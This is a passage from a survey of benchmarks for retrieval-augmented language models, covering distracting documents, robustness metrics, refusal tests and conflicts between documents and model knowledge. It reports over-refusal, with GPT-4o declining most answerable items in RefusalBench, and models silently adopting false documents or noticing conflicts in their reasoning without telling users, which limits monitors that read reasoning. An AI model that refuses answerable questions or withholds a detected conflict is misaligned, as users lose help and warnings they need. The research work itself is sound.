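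Other researchers have reported small gains from noise. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* presents NoiserBench, which tests several kinds of noise on seven datasets. Ungrammatical strings of words raised accuracy by an average of 3.32% for Llama 3 8B and 1.65% for Qwen2 7B. In the re-test, gains of this size appeared and disappeared with the wording of the prompt, so they are a weak reason to add noise on purpose. Fang and colleagues built RAG-Bench in 2024 alongside the RAAT training method. It sorts noise into relevant, irrelevant and counterfactual documents, and does not address whether noise can help.

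### How distracting a passage is

Even these categories are coarse, because two on-topic passages without the answer may differ greatly in how much they mislead. Amiraz and colleagues, in *The Distracting Effect*, therefore give each passage a score. They show a model the question q and a passage p that lacks the answer, and tell it to output "no response" if the passage doesn't contain one. The score is

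$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{no response} \mid q,p)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.1 to "no response", the passage has a distracting effect of 0.9. The score takes little computation because the model doesn't have to write anything.

One test question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again"; the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A passage written for the test says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, gave this passage a score of 1.00. The model answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even when it also had the gold document.

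To see whether the score predicts errors more generally, Amiraz and colleagues paired the gold document with either a weak distractor (a score below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). They averaged the accuracy over both orders of the two documents. The table gives the accuracy in per cent with the gold document alone, and the points lost when a distractor joined it:

| Model | Gold only | Lost with weak distractor | Lost with hard distractor |
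|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowered the scores of the seven models tested by 6 to 11 points, with the largest model losing the least. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 results that on-topic noise does harm, because the models are newer and *The Power of Noise* had measured the harm with the same awkward prompt that produced the gain from random documents.

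The passages that distracted one model also tended to distract the others, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely a property of the passage. But models may agree on which passages are worse and still differ widely in how much a given passage misleads them. In the paper's own example, the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

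The score also counts any answer as distraction, including a correct one from parametric knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this should affect all passages for the same question about equally, so comparisons between them remain valid. This is reasonable, but it doesn't justify using the same cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 for every question, since a passage may score above 0.8 just because the model knows the answer.

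Their most useful finding for people who build search systems is that better retrieval returns noise that is more distracting. Among passages without the answer, those that the retriever ranked higher had higher distraction scores, and adding a reranker raised the scores of the top five further. This makes sense, since the wrong passages that a good reranker ranks highly are the ones that look most like answers. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write on-topic passages without the answer, these were among the least distracting. A benchmark that fills its prompts with such passages would therefore probably make models look more robust than they are with a good search engine.

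### Robustness with ordinary search results

Amiraz and colleagues picked out the worst passages they could find, whereas Cao and colleagues used search results as they came and found that models usually coped well. The latest version of Cao and colleagues' benchmark has 1,891 questions and claims. It includes 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions need several passages) and MS MARCO (real Bing queries), 200 customer support questions from WixQA, and 191 scientific claims to verify from SciFact-Open.

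They ran every item with two retrievers, six numbers of documents (from 5 to 100) and three orders, which makes 36 answers per item for each model, besides the one without documents. In their notation, f(q,k,o) is the score on question q with k documents in order o, and f(q,0) is the score without documents. The no-degradation rate (NDR) is the share of trials in which documents do no harm:

$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{1}{|Q||K||O|}\sum_{q,k,o}\mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\big]$$

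Here Q, K and O are the sets of questions, document numbers and orders, and the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. Retrieval size robustness (RSR) is the share of trials in which the model does at least as well with k documents as it did with every smaller number:

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{1}{|Q|(|K|-1)|O|}\sum_{q,o}\sum_{i>1}\mathbb{1}\big[f(q,k_i,o)\ge f(q,k_j,o)\text{ for all }j<i\big]$$

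Retrieval order robustness (ROR) measures how little the score changes when the same documents appear in a different order. It uses the standard deviation σ across the orders:

$$\mathrm{ROR}=\frac{1}{|Q||K|}\sum_{q,k}\big(1-2\,\sigma_o[f(q,k,o)]\big)$$

As a small example, suppose that a model can name the 2021 Nobel winner without documents, and then gets these scores with them:

| Documents | Original order | Reversed | Reranked |
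|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It was right without documents, so each 0 counts as harm. Five of the nine scores are 1, which gives an NDR of 56%.

For RSR, going from 5 to 10 documents lowered the score in two orders and left it at 0 in the third, so one of the three trials passes. All three trials with 25 documents pass because their scores are at least as good as the scores in the rows above. RSR is therefore 4/6, or 67%.

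For ROR, the scores 1, 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.47, so the first row contributes 1 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.06. The other two rows contribute 1 each because their scores don't vary. The average is 69%. The row for 10 documents counts as perfectly robust to order, although every answer in it is wrong.

Cao and colleagues therefore also report a score that takes accuracy into account:

$$\mathrm{PWR}=(\mathrm{NDR}\cdot\mathrm{RSR}\cdot\mathrm{ROR})^{1/3}\times\text{average score}$$

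In the example, the cube root is 0.63 and the average score is 0.56, so the performance-weighted robustness is 0.35. A model that is always wrong would get 0 on this measure.

All eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models as small as Qwen3-4B, scored above 75% on the no-degradation rate and the two other measures. These scores seem to conflict with the losses from hard distractors and with RGB, where false documents overrode at least 90% of ChatGPT's correct answers, partly because the models are newer and partly because the tests measure different things. Wikipedia seldom contradicts the correct answer, and the retrievers usually found the answer, so most trials gave the model good documents. The edited-document tests show what happens when the documents are bad, while Cao and colleagues show how often models fail when the documents are mostly good.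 Their results are somewhat reassuring for a developer whose corpus resembles Wikipedia, but they don't show much about how models would handle a less reliable corpus that anyone can edit.

Robustness was much lower on WixQA, where the answers are long. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the variety of possible long answers and the length of the prompts. The scoring probably contributes too. Short answers score 0 or 1, so most comparisons end in a tie, which counts as robust. WixQA answers are scored by ROUGE-2, the share of the reference answer's word pairs that appear in the model's answer, and almost any change in wording changes this score. If documents had no effect and a model's scores just varied at random, it would pass the no-degradation test only about half the time. Its RSR would be about 29%, because the latest of i random scores has a 1/i chance of being the highest, and the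 average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 is 0.29.

Robustness scores also depended on how the model was set up. Qwen and GPT models became less robust when Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised their reasoning, even on simple questions. Claude models did better when the documents were presented as the output of a search tool. Qwen and GPT models did worse when using the tool was optional, and GPT-5 used it in only 33% of cases, compared with over 99% for the Claude and Gemini models.

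Cao and colleagues estimate that perfect robustness to the number of documents would raise GPT-5's accuracy by 8 points and Qwen3-4B's by 15. They get these figures by keeping the best answer each model had produced so far, across all document orders and smaller numbers of documents. This probably overstates the benefit, because a model with up to 18 attempts at a question will sometimes be right by luck.

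### When declining is the right answer

None of these robustness measures gives credit for declining to answer, so when the documents lack the answer, a refusal scores 0, the same as an invented answer. Training can also push models toward answering. When Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with hard distractors, its accuracy on Natural Questions when the documents lacked the answer rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. They count this as greater robustness, since the model was distracted less and used its parametric knowledge more. But under RGB's rules for negative rejection, each of those correct answers would count as a failure to decline.

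The better behaviour depends on the use. A company's help desk should not answer from memory when its manuals don't cover the question, while someone asking a general question would welcome a correct answer from any source. RARE, which alters both questions and documents, falls between the two, accepting a refusal only when neither the model nor the documents have the answer.

A test of whether a model declines to answer also needs questions that the model should answer. NoMIRACL, the multilingual dataset in the survey by Gao and colleagues, therefore uses two measures. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions without a relevant passage for which the model responds that an answer is present. Its error rate is the share of questions with a relevant passage for which the model fails to detect that there is one.

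Suppose that three systems each receive 100 questions that the documents answer and 100 that they don't:

| System | Correct answers out of 100 | Correct refusals out of 100 | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Always answers | 90 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Refuses selectively | 80 | 75 | 77.5 | 77.4 |

The first system scores highest if only refusals count, even though it is useless. Averaging the two columns puts the selective system ahead but still gives 50 points to a system that never answers. The harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), is stricter because it is zero whenever either score is zero.

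All such scores depend on sorting the questions correctly. RGB sorted them by whether a document contained the answer, but a passage can contain the right name without showing that it answers the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues sort them by whether the documents could support an answer. For the question about the 2021 Nobel Prize, a page that mentions Abdulrazak Gurnah only as a novelist contains the answer string but is not sufficient. A model that reads this page is correct to decline, though string matching would count the refusal as an error.

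### RefusalBench

The most detailed test of this kind is by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*. They started with questions that leading models had answered correctly from the documents, then had language models damage the question or the documents. If a model failed afterwards, the damage was therefore the likely cause. They used six kinds of damage:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
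| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | Revenue is given as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The text no longer names the chief executive |
| False premise | The question asks about a "Mars division" that doesn't exist |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two people's salaries |
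| Non-factual question | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes |

Each kind comes in three intensities. At low intensity, a competent model should answer despite the problem. At medium and high intensity, it should decline and identify the problem by choosing one of six codes. Four models wrote the altered items, following 176 recipes, and an item entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. An expert checked 180 items from each of the two resulting sets. The expert accepted 93.1% of those from RefusalBench-NQ, which has 1,600 items with one passage each, and 88.3% of those from RefusalBench-GaRAGe, which has 1,506 items with ten passages each.

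Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and model variants. These are the error rates of three of them on RefusalBench-NQ:

| Model | Refused although it should answer | Answered although it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32–42% (range for Claude models) | about 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

A test that measured only refusals would rank GPT-4o first, even though GPT-4o declined most of the questions it should have answered. The two error rates correlated at −0.78 across the models, so models that made fewer errors of one kind mostly made more of the other.

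GPT-4o's 62.8% refusal rate covers only the low-intensity versions of the questions, each of which contains a small flaw. GPT-4o had answered all the original questions correctly, so the rate doesn't mean that it would refuse most ordinary questions. Whether a flaw is small enough to ignore is a matter of judgement, and the four models that checked the items often gave different assessments of their quality. GPT-4o also answered 4.3% of the questions it should have refused and refused 88.4%, which leaves 7.3% unexplained.

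The main score is the mean of answer accuracy and refusal accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score on RefusalBench-NQ, 65.3%, with 57.7% answer accuracy and 73.0% refusal accuracy. Unlike in the example with three systems, a model can't score 50% by always refusing, because a refusal counts only if the model gives the right reason. A model that always refused with the same reason code would be right on about a sixth of the questions it should refuse, for a mean of about 8%.

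This rule makes the headline results look worse than most users would find them. Muhamed and colleagues stress that no model had a refusal accuracy above 50% with ten passages. The best was DeepSeek-R1 with 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 73.0% to 36.1%. But a model that declines because it thinks information is missing, when the documents actually contradict each other, still spares the user a wrong answer. On RefusalBench-NQ, GPT-4o gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its correct decisions to refuse. The rate of missed refusals is more worrying because it doesn't depend on the reason, and it was 53.7% for Amazon's Nova Premier with ten passages.

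Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of damage. With one passage, models correctly identified missing information in 76–98% of cases, but no model recognised a wrong level of detail more than 31.1% of the time. RGB's negative rejection test also covers missing information, and the best rate there in 2023 was 45%. The newer models may well be better at this, but the figures aren't directly comparable because RefusalBench's prompt explains the refusal codes. The models also used "missing information" as a catch-all for a quarter of all their responses, which raises their score on that category.

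False premises in questions also cause problems for RAG, because a search may return passages that seem to support the premise. In *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp*, models averaged 79.93% accuracy on NoiserBench questions with false premises. Accuracy fell to 34.20% when models missed the false premise and went on to use retrieved documents.

Muhamed and colleagues found that a model's own confidence rating is a poor guide to when a system should decline to answer. Models rated 73–99% of their responses at the highest of five confidence levels. At that level, Claude 4 Sonnet was right 68.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 40.6% of the time.

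The results for model size are mixed, although the paper's summary states that neither larger size nor longer reasoning improves refusals. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% across the sizes of OLMo-2, while the Qwen 1.5 models stayed below 17%. The claim about reasoning is based on one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which gained less than one point from up to 4,096 extra tokens of reasoning. Training had a clearer effect. OLMo-2 models refused more accurately when trained on pairs of better and worse answers than when trained only to imitate good ones, by a factor of 3.4 at 7 billion parameters.

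Muhamed and colleagues also want to solve the problem that weakened RGB, which is that models learn the test. Their software can write new items for every evaluation. They support this with a standard bound on sampling error. If a tester draws m independent new items, then the chance that the measured score ĝ differs from the true score g by more than ε is limited:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat g-g|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

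For m = 1,600, the right-hand side is 5% when ε is 0.034, so the score should be within 3.4 points of the true value 95% of the time. But the 1,600 items in RefusalBench-NQ all come from the same 100 questions, so they aren't independent and the real margin is probably wider. New items based on those questions would have the same weakness, and a developer could train a model on the published recipes. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge the risk of such training, but argue that the model would still have to apply what it learned to new questions.

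Small models may not decline to answer even when the prompt tells them to. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that such instructions fail when the context is misleading.

RefusalBench fixes the documents in advance, so it can't show whether a system that searches several times stops when it should. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests this with 889 questions that need a chain of searches. The flaw in a question can be an unknown answer, a false premise or missing detail, and it can occur at the first, a middle or the last step of the chain. For example, the first step is flawed in "What is the capital of the country where the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Mathematics was born?" because there is no such prize. A system that overlooks this can still find documents for every later step and give an answer that looks well supported. The benchmark also accepts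 a request for clarification or a correction of the premise, either of which would be more useful to the person asking than a plain refusal.

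## 2024 to 2026: false documents against what the model knows

A document with a false answer, unlike one with no answer, can contradict the model's parametric knowledge. The model can then follow the document, keep its own answer or tell the user about the disagreement. In RGB's test, ChatGPT almost always followed the document. But RGB did not vary how far the false answers were from the truth, so it couldn't show whether ChatGPT would have accepted any answer or only a believable one. It also didn't test the opposite case, where the document is right and the model is wrong.

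### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested both. They had GPT-4o write questions from existing texts: 249 on drug doses from UpToDate, a reference site for doctors, 238 on Associated Press news reports, 191 on Olympic records, and 200 each on years, names and places from Wikipedia. These add up to 1,278, although the paper gives the total as 1,294.

Each question comes with the excerpt that answers it and several altered copies. For doses, records and news, the researchers multiplied the correct number by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they made a slight, a significant and a comical alteration, so "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

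The model answers each question alone and then with one document. Wu and colleagues define two biases:

$$\text{context bias}=\Pr[\,r(q|c)\text{ wrong}\mid c\text{ wrong},\ r(q)\text{ right}\,]$$

$$\text{prior bias}=\Pr[\,r(q|c)\text{ wrong}\mid c\text{ right},\ r(q)\text{ wrong}\,]$$

r(q) is the model's answer to question q alone, and r(q|c) is its answer with document c. A model that ignored every document would have no context bias but a prior bias of 100%, and a model that copied every document would have the reverse. Accuracy, the third measure, is the average success rate in the two situations, so both models would score 50%.

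These are the results in per cent. The first two columns of figures cover questions on which only the model was right, and the next two cover questions on which only the document was right:

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the false answer | Took the right answer | Kept its wrong answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 | 4.2 | 74.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 | 5.1 | 65.8 |
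| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 | 4.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 | 5.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 | 4.1 | 50.0 |

All six models were much more likely to follow a false document than to resist a correct one. Llama 3 did no better overall than a program that copies every document.

The paper gives more than one figure for the same bias. In the abstract, GPT-4o adopts false content over 60% of the time, but its context bias in the summary table is 30.4%. That is half of the 60.8% above, and the table's figures for the other models are also halved, apparently because it counts the cases as a share of both situations together. The formula gives GPT-4o a context bias of 67.3%, because it also counts wrong answers that match neither the document nor the model's earlier answer.

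One of the paper's examples asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation in adults. The reference answer is 30 mg. GPT-4o gave these answers:

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 20 mg |
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o rejected the absurd doses but accepted 45 mg, a believable overdose and so the error a reader is least likely to catch. The example also shows how narrowly the two biases are defined. Because GPT-4o was wrong without a document, its answers with the four false documents don't count towards context bias. Only its answer with the correct document counts, as a success on prior bias. If GPT-4o had known the right dose and otherwise behaved the same way, accepting 45 mg would have counted as one context bias failure in four.

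### Plausibility and confidence

Across the whole benchmark, models also adopted a false answer less often the further it was from the truth, and Claude Opus adopted false answers 30% less than GPT-4o at the same distance. The headline rates are averages over the alterations Wu and colleagues chose, and would have been higher without the factors of 0.1 and 10. The effect of distance may partly explain why ChatGPT's override rate in RGB was at least 90%, since a typical false statement there, that New York hosted the 2004 Olympics, is wrong but not absurd.

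For names and places, some of the decline has a different cause. Asked without a document who partnered Whitney Jones in a 2007 tennis doubles draw, GPT-4o answered Tatiana Poutchek. Given a document that named "Sandy Bubbleyumya", it gave the correct answer, Sandy Gumulya. Similarly, it answered Kharkiv to another question without a document, but gave the correct city, Simferopol, when the document said "Simpsonsopolis". In both cases GPT-4o seems to have relied on the document and repaired the name, but ClashEval counts these answers as rejections of the document. Swapped names have long had this weakness, because they leave clues to the original answer.

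Models also preferred the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its answer when it had no document. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 depending on the subject, so a rise in confidence from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the chance of following the document by 6 to 27 percentage points.

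*From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) reports that documents changed models' answers more easily for facts that are unlikely to change than for facts that change over time or are open to dispute. This is unfortunate because a model's knowledge of unchanging facts is the least likely to be out of date.

Wu and colleagues then used confidence to choose between the answer a model gives without the document and the one it gives with it. Their program converts each answer's probability to a percentile and keeps the answer that ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. By the measures in the table above, GPT-4o adopted about 21% of the false answers instead of 61%, but it kept its own wrong answer in 17% of cases instead of 4%.

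Whether the method helps in practice depends on how often the documents are wrong. It prevents about 39 errors per 100 conflicts in which only the model is right, and causes about 13 per 100 in which only the document is right. It therefore reduces errors overall only if the model is right in more than a quarter of these conflicts. ClashEval weights the two cases equally, but in a well-kept corpus the document would usually be right.

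When Wu and colleagues added four documents per question, chosen by similarity, GPT-4o took the false answer in 38.3% of cases, down from 58.2% in a matching run with one document. It took the right answer from a correct document 86.8% of the time, down from 90.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that extra documents lower overall accuracy. That holds for Claude Opus, which took the right answer 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%, but the average of GPT-4o's two success rates rose from 63% to 70%. The extra documents may have helped because some of them contained the true answer.

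Wu and colleagues found that the prompt also affected whether GPT-4 followed the document. In a strict prompt, they told it to use only the document, and in a loose one, they allowed it to use its own judgement. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and its choice depended more on its confidence. Context bias therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and under some instructions, following a false document is the correct response.

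### Three views of correct behaviour

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, count an answer as correct if it follows the document. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions whose documents lack the answer, 1,500 whose documents contradict each other, and 1,000 "counterfactual" questions. The counterfactual questions are multiple-choice questions from school science tests, each paired with several paragraphs of invented evidence that a language model wrote for a wrong option. In one item, the text supports the claim that wood is magnetic. The model must answer "using only the information provided in the context", and it passes if it mentions the option that the text supports.

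This behaviour is desirable because a company's refund policy or a new court ruling may contradict what a model learned in training, and the model has no general way to tell a correction from a falsehood. If it rejects false documents that conflict with its memory, it will also reject some true ones. Developers who have vetted their documents will also want answers based only on those documents. Under FaithEval's instruction, "magnetic" is the correct answer.

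*HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for invented content, summarises the results as showing that models often fall back on common knowledge in the counterfactual task. It points out that developers mostly train models to be accurate about the world, which conflicts with what the task requires. A low score may therefore reflect training that most users would approve of.

*aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes FaithEval's counterfactual task, so a model scores higher there if it agrees that wood is magnetic. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model meant partly for legal work, uses only FaithEval's other two tasks, where the model should answer "unknown" or report a conflict. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests each question with two documents that differ only in whether they contain the key information. The model should answer when the information is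 present and decline when it is missing, so the test can detect answers from memory without rewarding a model for repeating a falsehood.

ClashEval and RGB both take the view that a model should keep to its own knowledge when that knowledge is sound. ClashEval mentions news reports from 2024 that Google's search summaries had told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned satirical or mistaken pages. But it is hard to know when a model's knowledge is sound. Without retrieved documents, GPT-4o answered only 46.7% of ClashEval's questions correctly, and only 8.8% of those about the news, so a model that always trusted itself would do far worse than one that always trusted an ordinary corpus.

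The choice between these views is most serious in medicine. *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, by Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, introduces MedCounterFact, a dataset in which models must compare treatments using counterfactual trial evidence. A model that follows this evidence is faithful to its documents but may recommend something harmful.

The remaining option is to report the conflict. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should recognise a conflict, identify the exact point in dispute and give both answers so that users can decide. This makes sense because users often have information that the model lacks, such as where the document came from or whether a policy changed last week. However, software that needs a single value can't use two answers, and a model with outdated knowledge will flag many conflicts needlessly.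 Of the three approaches, this one still has the mildest failures, because a wrong answer at least comes with a warning.

In 2023, models were poor at handling conflicts between a passage and their own knowledge. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to identify such conflicts, it detected 14.4% of them, or 63.9% if it wrote out its reasoning first. It raised almost no false alarms. When asked for one answer from the passage and another from its own knowledge, it got both right in 3.1% of cases. Writing out its reasoning raised this to 47.3%, and a prompt designed for the task raised it to 56.9%.

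The same reply can therefore pass one benchmark and fail another. Suppose that each benchmark included the question about the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature with the counterfactual document that names Haruki Murakami, and that the model knows the winner was Abdulrazak Gurnah:

| Reply | FaithEval, counterfactual | RGB, accuracy | RGB, error detected | Wang and colleagues, both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
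| "Haruki Murakami." | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| "Abdulrazak Gurnah." | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "The document names Haruki Murakami, but Abdulrazak Gurnah won." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "The document contradicts what I know, so I can't say who won." | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The two replies that give only one name get opposite results on FaithEval and on RGB's accuracy measure, so a developer who improves a model's score on one may well lower it on the other. The third reply passes on every measure, but it passes FaithEval only because the scoring accepts the expected answer anywhere in the output, even though the model ignored the instruction to use only the document.

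### How much of the harm comes from the falsehood

ClashEval's context bias covers only false documents, so it doesn't show how many of the lost answers a model would have lost with any document. Yigit-Sert's parametric override rates, the shares of its correct answers that a model loses when given documents, allow this comparison. Besides GPT-4o with all-clean and all-false passages, the experiment, on 100 questions from the TruthfulQA dataset, covered a smaller Llama model and mixtures of the two kinds of passage. The numbers of questions in brackets follow from the published rates:

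| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 clean | 0.378 (28) | 0.417 (20) |
| 2 clean, 1 false | 0.419 (31) | 0.479 (23) |
| 1 clean, 2 false | 0.459 (34) | 0.583 (28) |
| 3 false | 0.568 (42) | 0.563 (27) |

Yigit-Sert stresses that both models lost more than half of their correct answers when all the passages were false, but these losses exceeded those with clean passages by only 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. The GPT-4o difference is also uncertain because its set had only 74 questions. Its 95% range would be about 3 to 35 percentage points if the errors in the two conditions overlapped only by chance.

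The paper states that Llama answered 49 questions correctly alone, but all four of Llama's rates fit a total of 48, not 49. Yigit-Sert sees a sharp break for Llama when two of the three passages are false. That break amounts to five questions, and the rate then falls by one question when all three are false, so the break could easily be chance.

The clean passages came from a search that ranked Wikipedia paragraphs by the words they shared with the question and its correct answer, and cut each one to its first three or four sentences. The correct answer is therefore likely to appear in them, but the paper describes no check that it does. "Clean" means only that nobody had falsified the passages, so they may not be gold documents.

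Ratings in the same paper suggest that GPT-4o's wrong answers with false passages were quite different from those with clean ones. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. On average, the wrong answers scored 1.607 points higher with false passages than with clean ones. Since the maximum is 2, those with clean passages must have averaged below 0.4, so at least 17 of the 28 were hedged. By the same reasoning, at least 34 of the 42 wrong answers with false passages were not hedged. Many of the clean errors may therefore have been statements that the passages didn't settle the question, which the study counts as incorrect. If so, the excess of 0.19 understates the harm, because false passages mostly led GPT-4o to state something wrong without hedging.

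Yigit-Sert also defines a poison ratio curve, which plots accuracy on all 100 questions against the share of false passages (0, 33, 67 or 100%). Unlike the override rate, the curve includes questions that the model couldn't answer alone. A clean passage can help with those questions, so the curve describes what a user would experience.

### Whether models tell the user

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* examines what newer models disclose. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The questions came from Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA dataset, FaithEval's counterfactual task, and the psychology, economics and health questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The researchers kept a question only if every model answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without documents.

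For the exam questions, a language model expanded a plausible wrong option into a full document with references. The tested models then read the false document, wrote a justification of two to four sentences and chose an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the models had pointed out the conflict, either in the justification or in their reasoning.

Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. In every dataset except FaithEval, the models chose the document's answer more than half the time. The most common failure was what the researchers call silent adoption, in which the model follows the false document without mentioning a problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often, and GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings.

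FaithEval's invented evidence was the least persuasive, probably because claims such as wood being magnetic are obviously false. FaithEval would score a model's rejection of such claims as a failure. The prompts here also lacked FaithEval's instruction to rely only on the document.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so they sometimes detected a conflict without reporting it to the user. Gemini and Qwen also sometimes flagged the conflict and still gave the false answer. Claude did the opposite, warning much more often in its justifications than in its reasoning. Some of this difference may arise because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release only summaries of their newer models' reasoning, and a summary can omit a doubt.

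In a second experiment, the researchers embedded false documents in realistic requests based on 86 exam questions. One question concerns a man with a stab wound to the chest and signs of fluid pressing on his heart. The correct treatment is to drain the fluid around the heart, but the false document recommends draining the space around the lungs. The user wants help with personal study notes in the low-stakes version and with an emergency department's treatment protocol in the high-stakes version.

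A careful model should refuse more often when the stakes are high, or at least warn the user. Only Claude and GPT-5.4 complied less often with the high-stakes requests, and all five models gave warnings at similar rates at both levels of stakes. Claude refused more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim. GPT-5.4's approach is more useful to someone who needs the protocol, as long as the correction is prominent enough to notice.

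Warnings also became rarer as the documents became more plausible, falling from nearly all responses to about a quarter. This agrees with ClashEval, but the evidence is partly circular. The same five models rated the documents' plausibility, and the top rating means that a document agrees with established knowledge. A model that judges a document to be true will not warn about it. ClashEval's distances don't have this problem because Wu and colleagues set most of them by arithmetic.

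### Reading the reasoning

If models leave conflicts out of their answers, a user or an automated monitor might look for them in the reasoning. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested whether reasoning shows why a model sided with a document. The test used 200 questions, half about the most viewed subjects on Wikipedia in its source dataset and half about the least viewed, and eight versions of models such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered under different instructions:

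- **Challenge.** The conversation began with the question and the model's answer from an earlier run. The user then mentioned a source with a different, false answer and asked the model to think step by step. The paper counts well-known and obscure subjects as separate conditions. For obscure subjects, between 22% and 51% of replies, depending on the model, gave neither the false answer nor the correct one.
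- **Document only.** The model had to answer from the document alone. The eight versions gave the false answer 95% to 99% of the time and never the correct one.
- **Own knowledge.** The prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Some models still followed it, and Claude often did so with high confidence. For well-known subjects, 46% of the replies that followed the document were on questions that the model had got wrong alone, so these replies did not override correct knowledge.

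Across the challenge and own-knowledge conditions together, models gave the false answer in about 22% of replies, the correct one in 48% and neither in 30%. These rates are estimated from the paper's totals, because it gives no overall rates for these conditions. (The paper once gives the total of false answers as 2,763, but its figures for individual models add up to 2,263, which this estimate uses.) Changing the instruction therefore lowered the rate of false answers from 98% to roughly 22%. This drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in ClashEval, though part of it must come from obscure questions on which the models had no firm answer of their own.

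Jeripity Venkata then looked at 71 cases in which the same model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in another. In one case, the document falsely claimed that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki is a politician. Claude accepted this when challenged and rejected it when told to use its own knowledge. Both times it cited the same facts, that he is an astronomer, co-discovered a comet in 1965 and teaches guitar, and rated its confidence at 4 out of 5. Across the 71 cases, the average similarity between the two pieces of reasoning was 0.784, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer twice. Jeripity Venkata concludes that monitors should pay attention to a model's stated confidence and not to its arguments.

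The similarity score is weak support for this conclusion because it comes from an embedding model and, like the scores retrievers use, mainly measures whether two texts are about the same thing. Two arguments about Seki would score highly even if one concluded that he is a politician and the other that he isn't. The examples are more convincing than the average score. For obscure subjects, stated confidence explained only about 2% of the variation in whether a model had known the answer.

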